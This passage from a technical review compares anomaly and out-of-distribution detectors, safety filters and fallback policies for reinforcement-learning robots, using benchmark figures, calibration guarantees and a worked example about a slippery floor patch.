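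In their main tests, noise was present from the start and only its pattern changed. The errors were independent at first, and later each depended on an earlier one. PEDM was close to guessing in most of these tests because each step still looked normal. However, PEDM did better than DEXTER on severe one-step faults. When an outside force, corrupted actions or a changed body mass disturbed a simulated cart balancing a pole, PEDM had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER, and PEDM's CUSUM version raised an alarm within three steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

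Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, found that two statistics can replace the hundreds. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−Σ (x_last − xᵢ)² / σ²)

with s and σ as adjustable constants. Over 24 tests with correlated noise, the average AUROC was 0.82 for DEEDEE, 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why statistics that ignore the order of the earlier values work on this kind of noise. Part of the reason may be simple. If each error carries over 95% of the previous one, errors stay on the same side for a while, and the mean of ten readings varies about three times as much as it does with independent errors of the same size.

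Transition models can still detect some faults better than DEEDEE. On a simulated robot arm, PEDM, which uses a transition model, scored at least 0.95 on four of five severe faults, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72 on all five.

### What calibration on normal data can guarantee

A score becomes useful in operation only with a threshold. Designers usually record scores during normal operation and choose a high percentile. Conformal prediction makes this precise. Suppose there are 999 normal scores and the threshold is the 950th smallest. A new normal score then exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%, whatever the scores' distribution, provided the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the thousand. (Successive steps of one trip don't satisfy this condition, so it is safer to use one score per trip.)

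This guarantee only limits false alarms. A detector that outputs random numbers regardless of the robot's surroundings could be calibrated to give the same guarantee, but it would detect only 5% of anomalies.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee the detection rate for both states that the agent rarely visited in training and environments whose dynamics have changed. Five autoencoders learn to reconstruct the next state, given the current state. The alarm threshold is the δ-quantile of their errors on normal runs. The method raises an alarm if none of the five new errors is below this threshold. The claimed detection rate is 1 − δ.

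With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of normal errors, so each network's error exceeds it on about 95% of normal steps. Errors on anomalous steps exceed it at least as often if they tend to be larger than normal ones. That is plausible for many faults, but calibration data without anomalies can't establish it. If an anomaly leaves the errors unchanged and the five networks err independently, the method would raise an alarm on 77% of both normal and anomalous steps, below the claimed 95% for anomalous steps.

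Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to many false alarms. Their detector achieved overall AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on four simulated tasks, mostly better than earlier detectors. However, they don't report how often it detected anomalies at a chosen δ, so the scores are evidence that the detector is useful but don't show whether the guarantee holds.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

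*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The detectors learned from 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. The team then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Each fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps to raise an alarm.

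Five faults altered the recorded observations after the flight. The other four acted during the flight, so the policy could respond to them and steer into new states. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. "Time-series features" refers to a simpler method related to DEXTER.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
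| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings shift to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually grow too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
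| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Noise was almost perfectly detectable, but the last fault was hard for every detector. The result for the repeated command comes from the feedback loop between agent and environment. The density score doesn't use the actions, but the wrong engine commands soon take the lander to places it never visited in training.

Detection depends on the size of the fault as well as its kind. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when every movement was 15% too large and 0.93 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size. A robot with slightly worn feet is closer to the first case.

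PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but it took an average of 272 of the 334 steps to raise an alarm, counting flights without an alarm as 334. It was slow because its threshold was the highest score in a set of normal validation data. A single odd transition in that data can raise the threshold above most anomalous scores, even though they are higher than most normal ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so this problem doesn't affect it.

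A fast alarm can also be misleading. The time-series detector took only 73 steps to raise an alarm for late readings, but its AUROC was 0.533, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, so many of those alarms were probably raised by chance.

### Comparing the same moment in two flights

Testing a detector by checking whether its scores rise after a fault begins can mislead, because scores also change during a normal flight. A lander moves differently near the ground than high above it, and its legs touch the surface. If normal scores are always higher in the last two thirds of a flight, a fault that begins after the first third will appear to be detected even if it has no effect.

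Mittag and colleagues therefore use matched-time scoring. For every flight with a fault, they run a fault-free flight from the same random seed, then compare the two flights' scores at each step after the fault begins.

One detector uses Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Matched-time scoring lowered its AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. When the team labelled the later part of entirely normal flights as anomalous, the same detector scored 0.812, although there was nothing to detect. Matched-time scoring lowered PEDM's average AUROC only from 0.935 to 0.874. All the AUROCs in the table above come from matched-time scoring.

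The benchmark covers one environment and one trained policy, so the ranking of the detectors may not carry over to other agents. The warning about drifting scores seems to apply more widely, since eight of fifteen detectors in a later study by the same team falsely reported faults in normal episodes when the comparison was not matched.

### A simpler detector does as well

That study, by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a new detector called ACTI in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. ACTI was inspired by the physics of irreversible processes. One model estimates the probability density of the next state given the current state and action, and another estimates the density of the current state given the next one. The raw score is the difference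 between their logarithms:

i = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_reverse(s | s′, a)

ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i lies from its normal value at that time step, in either direction, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

It had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. At a threshold that detects 95% of anomalous steps, it raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps, compared with 22.0% for PEDM. It was also more than 100 times as fast.

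The reverse model was unnecessary. A control version that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging, did not differ significantly from the full version in AUROC or false-alarm rate. It was slightly better on a measure of precision and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Most of the measured improvement came from averaging, which added 0.040 to the AUROC at a medium fault size. Calibrating each time step separately added 0.009, and including the action added 0.010.

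The small benefit from including the action may be specific to these tests, because the policies were nearly deterministic and the agent's action could mostly be predicted from the state. Calibration by time step also suits episodes that start from a known point and follow a similar course. It is harder to apply to a robot that works all day, because its work has no natural starting point from which to count steps.

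The headline figures cover only four faults, because the team required faults whose strength it could control in all six environments. Three of these, noise, dropout and shifted readings, were already almost perfectly detectable on the lander. Late readings remained hard to detect, with ACTI reaching an AUROC of about 0.68 in the two environments where they could be tested. In Acrobot, a simulation of a swinging two-link arm, no detector exceeded 0.65 on the fault that depends on the action.

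Delays were much shorter than in the first benchmark, at 11.1 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM, but the faults, environments and threshold all differed. The threshold was now the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm, or 25 in a normal episode of 500 steps. The short delays are therefore less impressive than they look, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps.

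### How many alarms are real

The effect of a 12.8% false-alarm rate depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose the robot makes 100,000 checks and 1 in 1,000 is anomalous. ACTI detects 95 of the 100 anomalous checks but also flags about 12,790 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the roughly 12,880 alarms, or 0.7%, are therefore real.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, less than a hundredth of what it was, for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more anomalies, particularly subtle ones. How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only sends the robot along the long route, a false alarm on dry floor lowers the robot's average return by 3. If it calls a person, that person will soon stop paying attention.

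Requiring several alarms in a row adds little information, because ACTI's successive 20-step averages share 19 of their steps and their errors are therefore far from independent. The rule would help if the errors were independent. Suppose an anomaly lasts for four checks and 1 group of four in 1,000 is anomalous. With independent errors, the detector would flag all four checks in 81% of anomalous groups and in only 0.03% of normal ones, so about three quarters of the alarms would be real.

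## From alarm to action: anomaly scores as penalties, limits and triggers

An alarm protects the agent only if it changes what the agent does next. Designers can subtract the anomaly score from the reward during training, keep the agent out of situations with a high score, or hand control to a fallback when the score passes a threshold. All three treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous, although many are safe.

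### Is unfamiliar the same as unsafe?

Suppose the robot has a detector that raises an alarm for every unfamiliar image of the floor and never for a familiar one. After each alarm, the robot takes the long route.

| Event | Does the floor look unfamiliar? | True value of the short route | Effect of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | No | 9 | None |
| Smudge on the lens | Yes | 9 | Loses 3 |
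| Shiny patch | Yes | −10 | Gains 16 |
| Leaking pipe | No | −10 | None, so the robot falls on 40% of trips |

This detector is never wrong about what is new, yet it makes the robot avoid a safe floor and does nothing about the leak.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well unusual observations predict failure in a simulated robot arm whose policy turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Two of the monitors tested scored only how unusual the images were. They distinguished failed runs from successful ones with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on tasks from their training data, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on new tasks, presumably because every image from a new task is unusual, whether or not the arm succeeds. A monitor trained on examples of failure dropped only from 0.93 to 0.90, but someone had to collect and label those failures first.

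The claim that an agent's predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar situations is easier to defend than the claim that those situations are dangerous. Whether unreliable predictions make a situation dangerous depends on what could go wrong in it.

### Penalising anomalies during training

Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk (2024), in *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, build the anomaly score into the reward. Their method, AnoSeqs, has two stages. In the first, an agent explores a simulated "source" environment where accidents do no real harm. AnoSeqs keeps the state sequences that did not lead to a safety violation, damage or a failed episode, and trains an autoencoder to reconstruct them. The autoencoder is a transformer, so it can learn how states normally follow one another.

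In the second stage, the agent trains in a "target" environment where harm matters. If η is the anomaly score of the latest sequence, the reward at each step is

r = r_original if η ≤ θ
r = r_original − βη if η > θ

The threshold θ is the 95th percentile of the average reconstruction errors on safe source sequences. Some safe behaviour will therefore incur the penalty. The share is probably more than 5%, because the score gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. The penalty weight β was 100 in two experiments and 10 in the third.

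The table compares AnoSeqs with TD3, the ordinary algorithm it builds on, across 100 tests after training. In Ant Run, a four-legged robot incurs a cost when it runs too fast. In Point Goal, a simple robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In MetaDrive, a car has to avoid collisions and stay on the road.

| Task | Cost: TD3 | Cost: AnoSeqs | Reward: TD3 | Reward: AnoSeqs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
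| Ant Run | 471 | 418 | 1,431 | 1,189 |
| Point Goal | 53.1 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| MetaDrive | 19.7 | 15.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The clearest improvement is in MetaDrive, where cost fell by 22% and reward by about 5%. In Ant Run, cost fell by 11% but reward fell by 17%, roughly as expected if the robot just ran more slowly. The difference in Point Goal is noise, since costs there had a standard deviation of 17 to 19 between tests.

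TD3 has no mechanism for limiting cost, so it is a weak baseline. Kweider and colleagues also compared AnoSeqs with a Lagrangian method, ordinary cost penalties and Recovery RL, which uses a separate policy for risky situations. They report that AnoSeqs balanced reward and cost well, but show these results only as learning curves, without final numbers. In Ant Run, the Lagrangian method had the lowest cost but a low reward.

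The experiments also provide little evidence about unknown observations, although these are the paper's stated motivation. Kweider and colleagues describe the source environment in general terms as simpler and less risky than the real world, but they don't say how the source and target environments differed in any of the three tasks. If the two were the same, the experiments tested whether avoiding unusual sequences lowers the cost in a familiar environment.

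The penalty also stops working when training ends. The finished policy chooses actions without the autoencoder, so AnoSeqs has no effect on a patch that first appears after deployment. It can help if the patch appears during the second stage, because the robot is penalised on every crossing but falls on only 40% of them. A robot that still values the short route at 9 would switch to the long one once it expected a penalty of more than 3.

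### Limits on unfamiliar states

Enough reward can outweigh any penalty, so designers may prefer a hard limit. The simplest one allows action a in state s only if P(s, a) > c, where c is a threshold and the density P(s, a) measures how common that state-action pair was in the training data.

A familiar action can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. Suppose the short route begins with a narrow corridor where the robot can't turn round, and the patch lies at the far end. Entering the corridor has a density of 0.5, stepping onto the patch 0.0001, and every step of the long route 0.2. With a lower limit of 0.1, the robot may enter the corridor, but it has no permitted action left once it is in front of the patch.

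Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by scoring each action by the least familiar moment it will lead to, assuming the agent stays as close to familiar situations as it can:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)

For the corridor, G is −log 0.0001 ≈ 9.2, and for the long route it is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.6. The limit is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3, so the robot may take only the long route. To calculate G, an algorithm starts from −log P and repeatedly applies

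G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

This is the same idea as a shield's winning region, except that the agent avoids unfamiliar states rather than rule violations. If the next state is certain and G is exact, an agent that starts within the limit can stay within it forever.

How much freedom this leaves depends on how the data was collected. One of Kang and colleagues' examples is a system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. Random pushes produce data that is densest where the push is close to zero. But an agent that pushes this gently soon drifts out of the region, so it can stay in the densest data only if it starts from one of a few states. Data from a controller that stabilises the system doesn't have this problem.

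Kang and colleagues concede that a familiar input doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. In practice, neural networks also have to learn P and G from the same data used to train the policy. The method doesn't measure harm either, so if the training data included many falls, falling would count as familiar.

### UNISafe: adding the unfamiliar to the list of failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a method that addresses both known failures and unfamiliar situations. It starts from Dreamer, a world model that predicts latent states from camera images. People label failures in the training data, and a classifier learns to recognise them from the latent state.

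An earlier filter, LatentSafe, avoids known failures by searching through futures that the world model predicts. These predictions can be wrong where the model has no data. In one example, the model predicted that a simulated car driving into a region missing from the training data would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The filter would have learned from this that driving into the region was safe.

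UNISafe therefore trains an ensemble of five or ten networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a probability distribution. The uncertainty of an action is

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a version of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction separates ignorance from chance. If two networks each give a fall a 50% chance, u is zero. If one predicts a certain fall and the other a certain safe crossing, their average is still 50%, but u is log 2, or about 0.69.

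Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. In one experiment, the method finds the 95th percentile of u for each of 100 held-out trajectories and sets ε to the 96th smallest of these values. With a probability of at least 95%, a new trajectory of the same kind will have at least 95% of its steps below ε. As with other detectors calibrated on normal data, this limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar steps exceed ε.

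The next step is to enlarge the set of failures. If m(z) is the classifier's safety margin for latent state z, which is negative for known failures, UNISafe uses

ℓ(z, u) = min{ m(z), κ(ε − u) }

with κ as a scaling constant. This is negative if the state is a known failure or if the prediction that led to it was too uncertain. A reachability equation then looks ahead:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z, u), max over a of V(z′) }

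V is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If V is negative, even the safest actions lead to failure or into the unknown. (Training adds a discount factor so that the calculation converges.) The fallback policy picks the action with the highest V. During operation, the filter lets the ordinary policy act when V for the predicted next state is above a small threshold; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

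Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that has to pull out the middle one of three stacked blocks without dropping the top one. The table gives the results for 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ignorance (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
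| UNISafe without separating ignorance from chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row supports the entropy formula. A filter that also reacts to ordinary randomness prevents slightly more failures, but it often keeps the arm from finishing its task.

A real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe.

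The UNISafe paper also compares its filter with a penalty. An agent trained on the block task with a penalty on the same kind of uncertainty failed in 63% of tests. Adding the UNISafe filter to this agent reduced failures to 26%. With blocks of different size, weight and friction, the filter reduced failures from 95% to 36%. The comparison covers only one penalty weight, and the filtered agent ran out of time in 33% and 23% of the two sets of tests. Still, the 95% failure rate suggests that the penalty did little to keep the agent safe.

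UNISafe handles some harmless novelty well because it measures uncertainty about the predicted effect of an action, not about how the scene looks. When the team changed the colour of a Jenga block, the uncertainty stayed below ε and the filter worked as before. Larger visual changes pushed the uncertainty above ε.

### When the filter trusts a wrong prediction

UNISafe fails in the opposite case, when its networks treat a danger as familiar. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) placed a slippery zone in the path of a simulated car, which moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty hardly changed when the car entered the zone, because all the networks had learned the old speed and so agreed with one another. The car hit an obstacle. Another recent filter, ACoFi, adjusts itself when its safety estimates are inconsistent with one another, but it also reacted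 too late because those estimates came from the same wrong model.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state inferred from the latest observation and the one the model predicted. Recent prediction errors determine a radius q around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value V within that radius. The filter rarely interferes while predictions are accurate, because q is small, but q grows as they get worse, up to a fixed maximum.

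The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the method adjusts the quantile's level after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ means a larger radius. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error that exceeds the radius lowers αₜ by 0.04, and any other error raises it by 0.01. Without the maximum, about one error in five would therefore exceed the radius in the long run.

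The theorem for the complete method is much weaker. For a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with 95% confidence that at most 47% of prediction errors exceed the radius. It assumes that the run resembles the calibration data, which is doubtful when the environment has changed. It also gives no bound on accidents.

In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the car steered away in time. On a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, UNISafe rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative when the camera images arrived late. It also rescued many runs when someone's recorded movements jerked the pan, because such movements were missing from its data.

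The method can react only after at least one bad prediction. That is soon enough for the car, which speeds up some distance before the obstacle, but too late for the robot if its first sign of the leak is a fall. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty margin and tries to prepare the filter in advance by also training it against disturbances that shift the predicted next state.

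### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter can make an agent useless by refusing too many actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze. A randomly placed block appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes.

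The team calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. One used the latent state of the planner's world model. Another used a world model that had also learned to predict the safety labels. The third had its own encoder, trained on the safety labels alone.

| Filter's input | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
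| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall or the block. With the separate encoder, 7% did.

To explain the difference, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model never distinguished the two scenes in a pair. The block was in the image, but the encoder, which was trained without the safety labels, had discarded it. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

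They also define a measure called overlap, which requires only labelled data. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, and overlap is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe examples to refuse every recorded danger. Overlap was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. Real filters refused far fewer safe actions because they can make different decisions within a cell.

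An encoder could drop shininess as easily as the block, and the filter would then have to treat dry and shiny floors alike. The 2% limit doesn't rule this out because it is an average over all dangers. The first filter met it while accepting 15% of the dangers from the block.

### When a detour pays

An alarm can also trigger a switch without any learned look-ahead. Suppose a detector checks the short route while the robot is still at the junction. It catches 95% of patches and raises a false alarm on 12.8% of dry floors, the rates reported for ACTI. After an alarm, the robot takes the long route. A caught patch changes its average return from −10 to 6, a gain of 16. A false alarm changes it from 9 to 6, a loss of 3. If the patch is present on a share p of trips, switching pays when

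0.95 × 16 × p > 0.128 × 3 × (1 − p)

which holds if p is above about 2.5%. If only one trip in 1,000 has a patch, the alarms save about 0.015 points per trip and cost 0.38, so the robot would do better to ignore them. At the other extreme, always taking the long route is better than using the detector only if patches appear on more than 77% of trips.

Equivalently, acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the chance that it is real exceeds 3/19, or about 16%, however the detector works. If one trip in 1,000 has a patch, only 0.7% of ACTI's alarms would be real. Alarms caused by smudges and other harmless novelties count as false here, even though the detector correctly detected a change.

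When dangers are rare, it is therefore worth missing some of them to have fewer false alarms. A detector that caught half the patches but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be worth using if the patch appeared on more than about one trip in 2,700.

Late alarms reduce the benefit. Suppose the detector works only once the robot is on the patch, and half of the falls happen before the alarm. Even if turning back carries no penalty and no risk, detecting a patch then saves 6 points instead of 16, and switching is worthwhile only if patches appear on more than 6.3% of trips.

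### Does the fallback work in the new situation?

The example so far has assumed that the long route is always safe. But if someone has polished the whole building, the patch covers both routes. The long route is then worth −14 and the short one −10, so the detour loses 4 points. If more than 80% of patches covered both routes, the robot would do better to ignore even a perfect detector.

Mootz and colleagues state the same assumption explicitly in their guarantee. Refusing an action is safe only if the backup controller keeps the system in states from which it can recover. They checked this for the ball, which braked to a stop without later colliding in all 2,500 simulated runs they examined. The check would not be valid on a slippery floor. A wheeled robot moving at 1 metre per second stops within about 10 centimetres if the friction coefficient is 0.5, but needs about a metre if it is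 0.05.

Recovery RL, a method from 2021, trains one policy to pursue the task and another to return the agent to safety. It also learns to estimate the risk of each action, and the recovery policy takes over when that estimate is above a threshold. In one test, the recovery policy keeps an agent from hitting the walls of a maze. Because the switch depends on predicted harm rather than novelty, a harmless new colour need not trigger it. But both the risk estimate and the recovery policy have to extrapolate on a floor that was not in the training data.

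A fallback can also avoid an accident but leave the task unfinished. In Cao and Bansal's simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the timing or delayed the observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified ordinary progress as unfamiliar, so the fallback took over repeatedly until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's own filter intervened less often, but it also left more tasks unfinished after such changes, partly because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume from where the fallback left the arm.

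Stopping safely is difficult for some robots. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a walking humanoid that can trigger a safe stop, a controlled fall or a recovery movement. The monitor learned normal behaviour in simulation, and the team set its thresholds using three one-minute runs on the real robot. In 78 trials, it detected 56 of 63 anomalies, including pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor faults, while the best of three older detectors found 18.

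The monitor raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs (6.7%), but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. Munn and colleagues report how often the monitor detected anomalies, but not how much damage the responses prevented. They also stress that the monitor only starts responses prepared in advance and doesn't work out safe actions.

### Asking a person

If no prepared response is trustworthy, the robot can stop and ask for help. When UNISafe's filter rejects an action, it also calculates the uncertainty of the fallback action. If that is above ε too, the robot halts and requests help. The robot did this in the Jenga tests when the scene looked very different from the training data. The rule assumes that the robot can safely wait, and it would not have helped the car in the slippery zone, where the networks' predictions agreed throughout.

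A person can also tell a smudge from a patch, which makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose the robot loses 1 point to delay each time it calls a person, and the person always picks the better route. A false alarm then loses 1 point instead of 3, and a caught patch saves 15. With the same detector as before, asking is worthwhile if patches appear on more than 0.9% of trips, compared with 2.5% for an automatic detour.

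That advantage depends on the person's attention, and Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead operators to ignore alerts. If the person let the robot through on nine patches out of ten, asking would be worthwhile only if patches appeared on more than 18% of trips.
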